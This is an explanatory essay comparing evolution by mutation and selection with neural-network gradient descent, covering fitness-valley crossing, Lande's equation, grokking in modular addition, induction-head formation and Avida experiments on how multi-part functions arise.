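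Cancer provides examples of mutations that benefit a cancer cell only in pairs. Many tumor suppressor genes restrain cell growth, and a cell normally has two copies of each. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* explains that losing one copy may have no effect or even harm the cell, while losing both lets it outgrow its neighbors. The study's model shows that bursts of mutation help cells acquire such combinations, because a burst can supply the second mutation before the cells carrying the first die out.

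### When more than two parts are useless alone

A third part makes tunneling slower, but by much less than one might expect. A family of A carriers now needs to produce a family of AB carriers large enough to produce C. With three equal mutation rates, the third part multiplies the wait by

(*s*/*μ*)^(1/4),

or about 32 in the running example, whereas a guess based on the rarity of the mutation would make it 100 million. The population must also be larger for the formula to apply, at least several million. In smaller populations, A usually has to drift to fixation first, which takes about 1/*μ*, or 100 million generations, regardless of population size.

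If all the intermediates are completely harmless, each part beyond the third adds about 100 million generations in a population of 10 million, so the wait grows linearly with the number of parts. Gradient descent looked worse on this measure, because each part of the product that started out weak multiplied the wait instead of adding to it.

But Weissman and his coauthors leave out mutations that undo a step. Suppose a gene can gain its needed function through one particular mutation but lose it through any of a thousand others. Selection does not remove the broken versions while the part is still useless. Breakage then acts as if each useless part lowered fitness by 0.00001.

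| Parts needed | Generations if useless parts stay intact | Generations if they can break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 32 million | 2.4 billion |
| 4 | about 100 million | 7 trillion |

These estimates are for a population of 10 million that must acquire the parts in a fixed order. Allowing any order would shorten the waits, but not enough to change the pattern. With breakage, going from three parts to four makes the wait almost 3,000 times longer.

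So for two parts, the requirement that every stage must increase fitness is fairly weak, and breakage hardly changes that. For four or more, the requirement is nearly as strict as the simple picture suggests, unless something protects the intermediates. Weight decay had much the same effect on faint parts of a network.

### Many genes changing together

Sexual reproduction can separate variants as well as bring them together. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) analyzes both effects. A rare individual with both A and B mates mostly with individuals that have neither, and many of its offspring receive only one of the two. If the pair raises fitness by 1 percent, it can spread when rare only if this reshuffling, called recombination, breaks up fewer than about 1 percent of pairs per generation. Genes on different chromosomes separate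 half the time, which is too often for such a pair to spread.

The outcome is different if both variants are already fairly common. Suppose that A and B are on different chromosomes, each is present in 1 percent of a population of 10 million, and neither has any effect alone. Biologists call such variation cryptic. One newborn in 10,000 has both variants. If a new environment gives those with both a 1 percent advantage, A and B each have an average advantage of 0.01 percent. This is a thousand times larger than 1/N, so selection usually makes both variants more common at the same time.

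If *a* and *b* now stand for the frequencies of A and B, and *s* for the value of the pair, the changes in each generation are roughly

change in *a* = *a*(1 − *a*) · *sb*
change in *b* = *b*(1 − *b*) · *sa*.

Starting from 1 percent, both variants reach 50 percent after about 10,000 generations, and neither reaches fixation before the other begins to rise. An asexual population of this size would need about a million generations using new mutations alone. The faster rise requires both variants to be common already. If mutation produces a particular harmless variant only once in 100 million births, most populations of this size won't have it at 1 percent, let alone two such variants.

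In each equation, the last factor is the slope of average fitness for one variant, with the other held still. The factor before it, *a*(1 − *a*), is the genetic variance, which measures how much the population varies. Quantitative genetics applies the same idea to traits such as height that depend on many genes. Lande's equation, named after the biologist Russell Lande, gives the change in the average traits from one generation to the next:

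Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values, W̄ is the population's average fitness, and ∇ ln W̄ is the gradient of its logarithm. G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. If every trait had the same variance and all covariances were zero, the equation would describe ordinary gradient ascent with the variance as the learning rate. A trait with no genetic variance can't respond to selection. When two traits covary, selection on one also changes the other.

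We can apply Lande's equation to our two-part mechanism, with fitness again equal to 1 + 0.1*ab*, both averages starting at 0.1, and a genetic variance of 0.01 for each part. The slope for *a* is about 0.01, so *a* rises by about 0.0001 in the first generation, and so does *b*. Each part grows in proportion to the other's size. The averages reach 1 after about 2,350 generations, following almost the same curve as two weights that start at 0.1. This assumes that new mutations keep replenishing the variance.

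This is a serious problem for the original comment, because a sexual population with plenty of variation can change hundreds of genes in the same generation, and its average traits follow a gradient. The forum draft's objection to gradient descent also applies here, since each slope in Lande's equation describes a change in one average with the others fixed. At *a* = *b* = 0, both slopes are zero, so the equation predicts no change.

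Like gradient descent, the process can take steps that are too large. In *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, Ridenhour (2026) shows that a population's average settles reliably on a fitness peak only if the genetic variance is small enough for the sharpness of the peak. On a simple quadratic peak, the variance times the curvature must be below 2. The usual limit for gradient descent is the same, with the learning rate in place of the variance.

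In one of Ridenhour's examples, a population with a variance well above the limit jumps across a valley in a single generation, apparently avoiding harmful intermediates, and settles on another peak. But with a constant variance like the one in the example, any variance large enough for the jump would also make the original peak unstable, so the population could not have stayed there before the jump.

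### Selection on whole organisms

Lande's equation tracks averages, which hides an advantage evolution has in asexual populations. An asexual organism passes on its whole genome apart from new mutations, so selection can favor a successful combination of genes as if it were one gene (Grimmer 2026, *Direct From Darwin*). In a sexual population, recombination breaks up the combination, and the response to selection depends mainly on each gene's average effect across many combinations with other genes.

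A single network at the saddle point, where *a* and *b* are both exactly zero, never moves under gradient descent because the gradient of their product is zero there. A population centered on the same point can still evolve. Suppose that the two traits vary independently around averages of zero, each with a variance of 0.01. Some organisms then have two positive values and others two negative ones, and in both cases the product raises fitness. If these differences are heritable and there is no recombination, the two groups grow at the expense of organisms whose values have opposite signs. In a very large population, selection alone separates the two groups in about 1,000 generations, even though the average stays at zero.

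Lin, Granek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Selection in the Wake of Catastrophe*, study a related case in which strong selection acts on the many different variants left in a population after a sudden disaster. They conclude that the average traits follow Levenberg–Marquardt optimization rather than gradient ascent. Levenberg–Marquardt combines gradient steps with information about curvature.

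The reason is easiest to see for a population with a bell-shaped spread of traits near a smooth fitness peak. After a time *t*, selection has moved the average by

(V⁻¹ + *t*H)⁻¹ *t*g,

where g is the list of slopes, V is the table of initial variances and covariances, and H is the table of curvatures. At first the movement is close to *t*Vg, which is Lande's equation. Later it approaches H⁻¹g, which is Newton's method. H includes the cross terms that ordinary gradient descent leaves out, so selection among existing variants does take interactions between traits into account.

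This advantage lasts only while the necessary variants exist, since selection cannot favor a combination that no individual carries. Lin and coauthors derived the result for populations with little or no new mutation. They tested the theory by reanalyzing fitness measurements of many *E. coli* variants exposed to antibiotics and calculating how a mixed population would recover. This is a less direct test than observing a recovery.

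### Are genetic effects mostly additive?

Geneticists often find that simple sums of genetic effects account for much of the variation in a trait, but this finding depends on how common the variants are, and it can hide a mechanism whose parts were useless alone. It therefore doesn't show that evolution rarely has to build parts that only work together. That would follow if each variant raised or lowered the trait by about the same amount whatever the other genes were, because most useful changes would then help on their own.

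Take a sexual population in which A and B each have a frequency of *p*, and fitness rises only when an organism has both. This is pure epistasis, meaning that the effect of each variant depends on the other. The share of the variation in fitness that a simple sum of separate effects can account for is

2*p* / (1 + *p*).

| Frequency of A and B | Share that looks additive |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent |
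| 10 percent | 18 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 90 percent | 95 percent |

Every row has the same explanation. When 90 percent of the population has B, a new copy of A nearly always occurs with B, so A seems to have a steady effect of its own. When both variants are rare, almost all the variation comes from the combination. Measurements in a population that already has a working mechanism therefore can't show whether the mechanism's parts were useful when they first appeared.

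Lin and colleagues discuss a pair of *E. coli* genes, *gdhA* and *gltB*, with the reverse pattern. Reducing the activity of either gene alone has little effect, but reducing both kills the cell. A researcher who tested the genes one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. The pair shows that genes can interact strongly, but these genes back each other up, rather than being parts that must both be present.

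Strong interactions between genes also change the fitness landscape. In the NK model, a standard model of fitness, each gene's contribution depends on its own state and on K other genes, with values drawn at random. If K is zero, the effects are additive and there is a single peak, which a population can reach by improving one gene at a time. Chen and Tang (2025) prove in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* that when each gene interacts with a fixed fraction of the genome, the number of nearly optimal genomes, each differing from the others at about half its genes, grows exponentially with genome size.

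A population can't move between these genomes while staying close to the maximum fitness unless at least one generation changes about half the genes. But if each gene interacts with a small enough fraction of the others, there are small-step paths that stay above a given lower level of fitness. The model's values are random, whereas evolutionary history may make the interactions between real genes more orderly. The theorem also concerns movement between very fit genomes, so it does not rule out a long series of improvements starting from a poor one.

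The reply is therefore somewhat convincing for traits influenced by many variants of small effect, where Lande's equation works well. But it doesn't solve the problem for a mechanism that needs several new parts before it does anything.

### When mutation and selection reproduce gradient descent

If many small variants behave like a gradient, a sequence of single mutations may do so as well. Suppose that mutations change a trait up or down by a tiny amount *d* with equal probability, and that each one reaches fixation or disappears before the next arrives. If the slope of fitness is *g*, an upward mutation has an advantage of *gd* and a downward one has an equal disadvantage. Under the fixation formula, the difference between their chances of success is almost exactly *gd*. With N*μ* new mutations per generation, the average change per generation is

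½N*μd*² · *g*.

This is gradient ascent with a learning rate of ½N*μd*². Each accepted change involves only one mutation, but over many mutations the population moves in proportion to the slope for every trait. Updating one trait at a time therefore doesn't prevent evolution from following the gradient.

Drift doesn't remove this average push either. In the population of 10,000 with an advantage of 0.00001, about 525 of every 1,000 successful mutations go upward and 475 go downward. The upward trend matches the random variation after about 400 fixations, which would take 40 billion generations if suitable mutations occur once in 100 million births. Noisy training also preserves a faint slope on average, but evolution gets far fewer samples from which to recover it.

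Several authors have proved more general versions, including Whitelam's result for a simple genetic algorithm. According to Grimmer, Whitelam and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2021 using a rule from physics that accepts every improvement and sometimes a change for the worse. Grimmer objects that it does not describe genetic drift. He gives more credit to a 2023 result by Kucharavy and colleagues, who started from a population-genetic model by Gillespie and Allen Orr and obtained stochastic gradient descent as a limiting case.

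Grimmer's own derivation starts with an asexual population whose genes are continuous numbers. Mutations are random and equally likely in every direction, and an organism's fitness does not depend on how common its type is. He follows a lineage whose members stay close together. Selection moves the lineage's average up the gradient of log fitness, with its spread acting as the learning rate.

The simulation is faithful only if the variance of the random noise in each generation equals the variance that mutation adds, minus any growth in the lineage's spread. With this noise, stochastic gradient descent and several variants of Newton's method are valid simulations of evolution. Adam is too, but only after a change to its momentum, which carries earlier updates forward.

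In *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, Vanchurin (2026) derives Lande's equation from the Price equation, a general accounting identity for how selection changes an average. His main derivation assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average, and that fitness and the link between genes and traits are both nearly linear across the range of variation in the population. An appendix adds corrections for curvature.

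All these results assume changes small enough that their effects add up, as in a tiny step of gradient descent. The theorems therefore cover parts that are weak but already slightly useful together, as in the product with both values at 0.01. When both values are exactly zero, the theorems predict only random movement, which may eventually move the population to a point where there is a slope.

The bacterium with neither enzyme does not meet the conditions, because a single DNA change can't give it a billionth of an enzyme and its fitness jumps when it gains the second enzyme. The valley-crossing formulas apply instead.

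Grimmer shows that a population can cross a region of equal fitness even without drift. In his example, fitness is constant along the corridors of a maze, zero at the walls, and higher beyond a single exit. Mutation spreads the population along the corridors until some of it reaches the exit, and selection then favors the fitter variants beyond it. For most of this time the population's average has no useful slope to follow, but the population as a whole still leaves the maze at a predictable time.

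That prediction treats the population as a smooth distribution, in which even a tiny fraction of one organism can acquire the beneficial combination of mutations and multiply. Weissman and colleagues' formula implies that, for two mutations with the rates and 1 percent benefit of the earlier example, a real population would need about 64 trillion individuals before chance stopped mattering.

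## Controlled experiments on networks learning multi-part solutions

The formulas so far describe mechanisms that a theorist wrote down in advance. In the experiments below, small networks developed their own mechanisms while training on tasks with exact rules. Researchers worked out how the finished networks solved the tasks, then went back through training to see when each part had appeared.

### Addition on a circle

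In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network added pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around at 113. Each training step used the same 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, so the gradients had no sampling noise. The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but failed on the others. After around 10,000 steps, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to almost 100 percent, a delayed improvement called grokking.

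The finished network treats addition as rotation:

1. For a chosen frequency *k*, it turns each input number *a* into an angle of 360° × *ka*/113 and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two inputs using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar one for the sine. The results describe the angle of the sum.
3. For each possible answer, it rotates back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine. The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.
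4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The main network used five frequencies. One frequency would barely have been enough, because the right answer would have scored 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. With five frequencies of equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

The steps within one frequency depend on each other. The two angles are useless unless a later layer combines them, and the combined angle is useless unless an output weight responds to it. But the network adds the frequencies' contributions together, so each complete frequency can help even if the other four never form.

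To check this account, Nanda and his coauthors removed frequencies from the network's output one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing any other did not increase it. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent.

### Progress before the improvement

Two measures track this algorithm during training. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the output, so it falls as the circular algorithm improves. The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs. It rises when the network starts to depend on the circular algorithm for pairs it had memorized.

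| Phase | Steps | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network therefore built most of the general algorithm while its visible performance stayed the same. Four more runs from different random starts went through the same phases. Memorization ended around step 1,400 in every run, but the later phases varied in length. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the improvement on unseen pairs came late because noise from the memorized solution interfered with the general one until the cleanup phase.

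Both measures use the key frequencies that the researchers identified in the finished network. The measures show that these frequencies grew steadily, but not how many others grew for a while and then shrank.

### Was the general algorithm in the gradient from the start?

Generalizing from these results, Mikhail Samin argued on LessWrong that almost from the start, the gradient points mostly toward memorization and slightly toward the general algorithm. On this account, the network builds both at once, and the general algorithm shows up in the test results only when it is accurate enough to take over. Many people had instead imagined that a network memorizes its data, then drifts among equally good solutions until it stumbles on the general one.

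The measurements support most of this. The excluded loss had been rising for thousands of steps before the network improved on unseen pairs, so a lucky discovery at that point can't explain the improvement. The claim about the start is less certain, because Nanda and colleagues describe the key frequencies as unused during memorization. In an online discussion of the work, Nanda pointed to an animation in which the starting weights already seemed to place the numbers in a rough circle, but he said that a lucky start is hard to distinguish from something the network finds by chance in the first 200 steps.

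He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied the start of training more closely. They trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons to add numbers, with sums wrapping around at 23, mainly using the complete set of pairs. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of each of the 11 possible frequencies, and at first all 11 develop in parallel.

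For one neuron and one frequency, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights, β the size of the wave in the output weights, and D the mismatch between their phases. The theory uses neurons that square their input, so the input wave counts twice and the useful output is proportional to α²β cos D. Leaving out constant factors, the early growth is then

rate of change of α = 2αβ cos D
rate of change of β = α² cos D.

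When three factors multiply each other, growth magnifies small differences. If a frequency's size grows in proportion to its own square, a frequency that starts at 0.011 reaches 1 when one that started at 0.01 has reached only about 0.1. In the two-part product, where growth is proportional to size, the second frequency would have reached 0.91. Each neuron therefore ends up with one dominant frequency, which started with a good combination of size and alignment.

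A bad starting phase doesn't prevent learning, because training also rotates the two waves into alignment. Unlike a weight in Shamir's chains, a wave can reverse without shrinking to zero first.

So Samin's claim holds in this setting, but in a limited sense. The gradient favored many fragments from the beginning, including many frequencies that the finished algorithm doesn't use. The algorithm consists of the frequencies that grew fastest.

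No single neuron in the finished network gives reliable answers, because each adds errors that depend on its phase, and these errors cancel only when many neurons contribute. But when the starting weights are small, each neuron at first grows almost independently of the others. A mechanism with hundreds of cooperating neurons therefore needs only three factors to grow together at a time, and many of these small groups can grow in parallel.

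Samin also described the two algorithms as being in the same valley of the loss. A commenter objected that a network mixing two algorithms is running a third, which belongs to a different valley. They disagree largely about what counts as the same algorithm, which doesn't affect the measured growth of the frequencies.

### Merging shallow rules or stumbling on the right one

Before Nanda and his coauthors worked out the algorithm, people on LessWrong were debating two other explanations of grokking. The AI researcher Quintin Pope proposed that a network begins with many shallow circuits, each handling one or a few examples. A circuit that handles more examples is reinforced by more of the training data, so shallow circuits gradually merge into broader ones and then into a single general rule. Halfway through learning modular addition, for instance, a network might contain a circuit for ordinary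 addition, which is right whenever the sum doesn't wrap around.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the network memorizes quickly and that its parameters then drift mostly at random. If they come close to the general solution, the network adopts that solution quickly, because it can give the right answers with more confidence. Shah's account differs from Pope's, in which every stage is useful, because it relies on luck to get the network from memorization to near the general solution.

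Shah proposed testing whether a network that has memorized its data has also come close to the general solution. The network's gradients are tiny at that point, so if it is close, raising the learning rate a hundredfold should make the rest of the process about a hundred times faster.

A commenter tried this on modular addition. A hundredfold increase ruined the accuracy, but a tenfold increase shortened the final stage from about 1,700 steps to 150, which Shah took as fairly strong evidence for his view. In his own runs, Pope then raised the rate tenfold or fiftyfold after 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the training data first collapsed in both cases. The network later reached full accuracy on unseen examples sooner than usual with the fiftyfold increase, but never did with the tenfold increase.

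The commenter's further runs gave mixed results. On a harder permutation task, a higher rate never helped. On modular division, a rate five times higher worked very well when used from the first step but destroyed the network's progress when introduced partway through. Shah eventually agreed that simply raising the rate after grokking starts doesn't work.

These tests couldn't settle the question, because a higher learning rate changes the path training takes as well as its speed. In the first test, the training pairs may also have leaked answers to the unseen pairs. If 3 + 5 is among the training pairs and 5 + 3 is not, a network can get the second right by memorizing the first and learning that order doesn't matter. Accuracy on unseen pairs was already close to one half when memorization finished, about what this shortcut would produce.

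The later measurements count against random wandering, because the key frequencies became steadily more important. They don't fit Pope's account very well either, because each frequency applies to every pair from the beginning, though faintly, whereas Pope expected circuits to start with a few pairs and spread.

Pope's idea that broader circuits get more support holds in a simple example. Suppose a model has 100 training examples and 101 weights, one private to each example and one shared by all of them. The prediction for each example is its private weight plus the shared weight, and the right answer is always 1. If all weights start at zero, the loss gradient for the shared weight is 100 times as large as for each private weight. Plain gradient descent ends with the shared weight at about 0.99 and the private ones at about 0.01.

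Adam's rescaling removes this advantage, so all 101 weights move at the same speed and end at 0.5. Nanda and colleagues used a version of Adam, so extra support for broad circuits probably isn't the main reason their network ended up using the general algorithm.

A commenter on Samin's post gave a simpler reason why memorization comes first. A lookup table can grow one entry at a time, and each entry reduces the loss immediately, but the general algorithm has several parts that must all be nearly right. This agrees with the equations, in which separate entries add and the parts of a frequency multiply.

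### What weight decay contributes

The frequencies could have grown because they already reduced the loss slightly, or because weight decay favored them. When Nanda and his coauthors removed weight decay, the network memorized its training pairs and never generalized. The excluded loss didn't rise, which suggests the general circuit never formed. In the main run, the total size of the weights fell during circuit formation while the training loss stayed flat, which also suggests that weight decay was the reason the frequencies grew.

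Weight decay can help the general circuit grow in modular addition, even though it could prevent faint parts from growing in the product equations, where no other solution competed with them. In modular addition, memorization has already made the loss tiny, so its slopes are tiny too. Weight decay keeps shrinking the memorized solution, which raises the loss a little and restores some of the slope. The general circuit can then supply the right answers with smaller weights. Nanda and his coauthors give a similar explanation but describe it as speculation.

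The effect of dataset size fits this explanation, because memorizing more pairs takes larger weights, while the general algorithm needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are.

| Share of pairs used in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 or 20 percent | No generalization within 40,000 steps |
| 30 to 50 percent | Grokking, sooner with more data |
| 60 percent or more | Immediate generalization |

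When the numbers wrapped around at 53 instead of 113, the network had far fewer pairs to memorize and generalized only with stronger weight decay. It generalized immediately when the numbers wrapped around at 401.

The effect depends on the kind of pressure toward simplicity. Dropout also produced grokking in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of each weight never did. Nanda and his coauthors suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the circular algorithm needs to spread it over many.

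The networks that generalized immediately also had weight decay, so the loss alone may not have been enough. The equations from He and colleagues suggest that it can be, because the frequencies grow even though the equations include only the slopes of the loss. He and colleagues also ran a grokking experiment with 75 percent of the pairs and strong weight decay. While the network memorized its training data, all the frequencies in a neuron grew at different speeds. Then the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others. The weights as a whole were still getting larger at this stage, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the loss was still driving growth. Weight decay became the main force only after about 10,000 steps.

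In experiments with plenty of data, a half-formed circuit can grow because it reduces the loss. When data is scarce, memorization leaves little loss to reduce, so the circuit's growth depends mostly on weight decay. Training in these runs effectively minimizes the loss plus a penalty for large weights, so a change that barely affects the loss can still lower the total.

### Induction heads and missing partners

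An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copies the token that came after it. If "cat" was followed by "sat" earlier in a text, the head predicts "sat" when "cat" appears again. This takes two layers. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about "cat" to the position of "sat". The induction head in the second layer then attends to the position with this information and copies the token there.

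Nanda and colleagues discuss a task in which a previous-token head and an induction head are useful only together. The network sees random tokens, except that one stretch of the sequence appears twice. Neighboring tokens are otherwise independent, so a previous-token head can't improve predictions by itself, and an induction head has nothing to search for without a previous-token head. Networks trained on this task still develop both.

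The usual biological explanation, that one part was useful before the other appeared, is therefore incomplete. Nanda and his coauthors think it more likely that a random network already contains weak versions of many circuits, and training strengthens those that help. For example, a first-layer head that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions gives a tenth of it to the previous token, which may be enough for a second-layer head to start using. They suspect that random drift in the weights also helps, but did not measure how much either contributes.

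*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly such parts depend on each other. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorizing them didn't help. For a long time, the two-layer network guessed between the two labels it had just seen, which made it 50 percent accurate. Then its accuracy rose to more than 99.9 percent.

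Singh and colleagues used a method called clamping, in which they set the activity of one part to an ideal pattern throughout training while the rest of the network learned normally. In these tests, only one of the second layer's heads was active. They identified three sub-circuits: one in the first layer that finds and copies the previous token, one that matches the final character to the earlier one, and one that copies the earlier character's label to the output.

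| Sub-circuits supplied | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| First layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth curve |
| First layer and matching | Copying | A smooth curve with no plateau |

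We would expect this pattern from parts that multiply each other. In the product equations, when three parts start at 0.1, supplying one cuts the wait from about 9 to 2.3, and supplying two cuts it to 0.6. Singh and colleagues used a similar three-part product to guide their experiments.

Supplying only the first layer's attention pattern, without the information it copies, barely changed the curve. The pattern was therefore not the main cause of the delay, though researchers often track it to see whether an induction head is forming. Adding more kinds of characters to the data slowed matching, adding more labels slowed copying, and either change delayed the whole circuit.

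These results are good evidence that much of the plateau occurred because each part could make little progress until the others had developed. They are weaker evidence about whether the parts must change in the same step, because clamping supplies a finished partner from the beginning, like giving the bacterium enzyme B and waiting for enzyme A. To test simultaneous change, researchers would have to leave all the parts unfinished and train them in turn.

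The full network also had far more induction heads than it needed. Removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, it always learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning by giving the network more chances of a good start. They also make it easy to misjudge a part's importance by removing it, as with the *E. coli* genes that back each other up.

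Early in training, the first-layer heads reduced the loss directly, perhaps by learning simple associations between tokens, but they later stopped doing so. They may therefore have had another use before they became part of the induction circuit, whereas previous-token heads in the random-token task could not have. An earlier use still wouldn't prove that it helped the circuit develop.

### Skills that arrive in sequence

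When several patterns are useful separately, training often learns them one after another. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) used sequences in which each token depended on the previous 12. These 12 were divided into three groups of four, and the most recent group had the strongest influence. At first, all three attention heads in a one-layer transformer focused on the strongest group. Later, one head shifted to the second group while the other two stayed on the first. Eventually, each head focused on a different group.

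For each group, the network has to learn both where to look and what to do with the tokens there, and it learned these two parts together at each stage. When one head left the first group, the others made up for its missing contribution. Ordinary slopes can produce this adjustment without coordinated planning, because as one head contributes less to the first group, the remaining error changes the slopes for the others.

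The heads failed to coordinate when they started with exactly equal attention weights. Their gradients were the same, so they stayed identical and learned only the first pattern. The gaps between stages also depended on the data. When all three groups were equally important, the network learned one pattern and then the other two together. With less training data, it completed fewer stages.

Yüksel and colleagues show how heads can divide a task without a plan coordinating their changes. But each group of heads improves predictions on its own, so the experiment doesn't test whether training can build a group that is useless until complete.

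Networks can also learn unrelated skills one after another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent sparse parity tasks, one appearing ten times as often as the other. The network began to improve rapidly on the rarer task only after it had learned the common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

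They reproduced it in a simplified model where two skills share 1,000 weights. Suppose one weight has a slope of 1 from the common skill and −0.1 from the rare one. Plain gradient descent uses the total, 0.9, so the rare skill still has a small influence. An optimizer that uses only the sign of the total makes the same move it would make if the rare skill didn't exist. When this happens across many weights, the rare skill makes almost no progress until the common one is nearly learned and its slopes shrink.

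In the model, plain gradient descent learned both skills from the start, and the rare one took longer roughly in proportion to its rarity. With the sign-based optimizer, the rare skill took about twice as long, however rare it was. Adam fell between the two. Changing every weight in each step therefore doesn't guarantee that a network learns every skill at once, because a strong gradient from one skill can outweigh a weak gradient from another.

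If a network starts learning one skill when it finishes learning another, the earlier skill may be a part that the later one needs, or it may just have been using the same weights. Liu and colleagues also found this pattern when one task did depend on another, so timing alone can't distinguish the two cases in a training record.

Clamping doesn't fully solve this problem. Supplying a finished skill also removes the gradients for learning it, which could speed up the learning of an unrelated skill. A better test would remove the first skill from both the network and the training task. If the network then learns the second skill easily, that skill didn't depend on the first.

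### What small networks can't settle

To study a mechanism before it works, researchers need to know what it will become, which is easier on tasks with a clean solution. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that even some other kinds of modular arithmetic have no known algorithm to look for inside a network. Nobody knows the best internal solution for many of the patterns in language.

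Networks can learn different mechanisms for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies of modular addition found different circuits when researchers changed the training settings. Simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers in the task, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. A circuit may therefore develop differently in a toy transformer than in a large model.

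The modular addition network also had more than enough parameters to memorize its few thousand examples and then replace what it had memorized. Samin noted that large language models, by contrast, have too few parameters to memorize all their data. Memorizing and generalizing could therefore conflict differently in them, and weight decay could have a different role.

Multi-part mechanisms could be easier or harder to build in larger networks. In a large model, a part that one circuit needs may already exist because another circuit uses it. But many circuits compete for the same weights, and useful mechanisms may need more than the three coupled factors in these experiments. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

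The mechanisms that get studied are also a biased sample, because researchers start with a circuit they found in the finished network and trace its history back through training. This misses circuits that never formed, either because their faint parts never grew or because they needed so many parts that the gradients were useless. The successful cases show that gradient descent can assemble some parts that depend on each other, but we can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

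## Experiments with evolving organisms, programs and networks

With evolving populations, researchers can choose a function in advance, run the experiment many times and count the failures. They can also stop rewarding the simpler functions and check whether the complicated one still evolves.

### A hard function with and without easier ones

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. Each population held 3,600 programs that reproduced asexually, and copying the ancestor introduced an average of 0.225 mutations.

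Programs needed energy to run, so those with more energy reproduced faster. A program received extra energy for reading strings of 32 bits and writing the correct result of a logic function. Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions. The easiest doubled a program's energy supply, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. If even one of the 32 bits was wrong, the program received no extra energy for EQU.

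| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the easier ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of leaving one or two of the eight easier functions unrewarded, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in at least one population for each combination, so no particular easier function was essential. But EQU never evolved when none of the easier functions was rewarded. The populations rewarded only for EQU produced an average of 21.5 million genotypes, more than the 12.2 million in populations rewarded for every function, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the failure.

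Fifty failures don't prove that EQU can't evolve without easier functions. If each population had a 5 percent chance of success, all 50 would still fail about one time in 13. Still, the difference between 0 and 23 successes out of 50 is far too large to be chance.

No single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the easiest functions, so several instructions had to come together before a program earned its first reward. Populations therefore crossed gaps of a few instructions many times, but none crossed the gap of at least 16 mutations from the ancestor to EQU without rewards along the way. Gradient descent behaved similarly on parity tasks, where small leaps were feasible and large ones were impractical.

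An obvious objection is that the researchers made the problem easy by rewarding useful halfway stages. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such stages, and that removing them had the predicted effect. This is a good defense of the theory, but the experiment can't show how often such a series of rewarded stages occurs in nature.

### Steps that did not pay

Lenski and his coauthors also traced the complete ancestry of one successful population. They counted a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Fewer than half of these steps (45) increased fitness when they happened, while 48 had no effect and 18 reduced it.

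Many of these steps probably contributed nothing to EQU. Fifteen of the 18 harmful ones reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, and they may have spread only because a helpful mutation soon followed in the same lineage. Step 110, however, destroyed one of the easiest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype, but the next step in the lineage produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the first program that could perform EQU, the program could no longer do so.

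In two of the other successful populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. These are short versions of stochastic tunneling, in which the second mutation occurs before selection has eliminated the first. They show that not every step has to be beneficial, although each harmful step came at the end of a long series that had already produced several useful functions.

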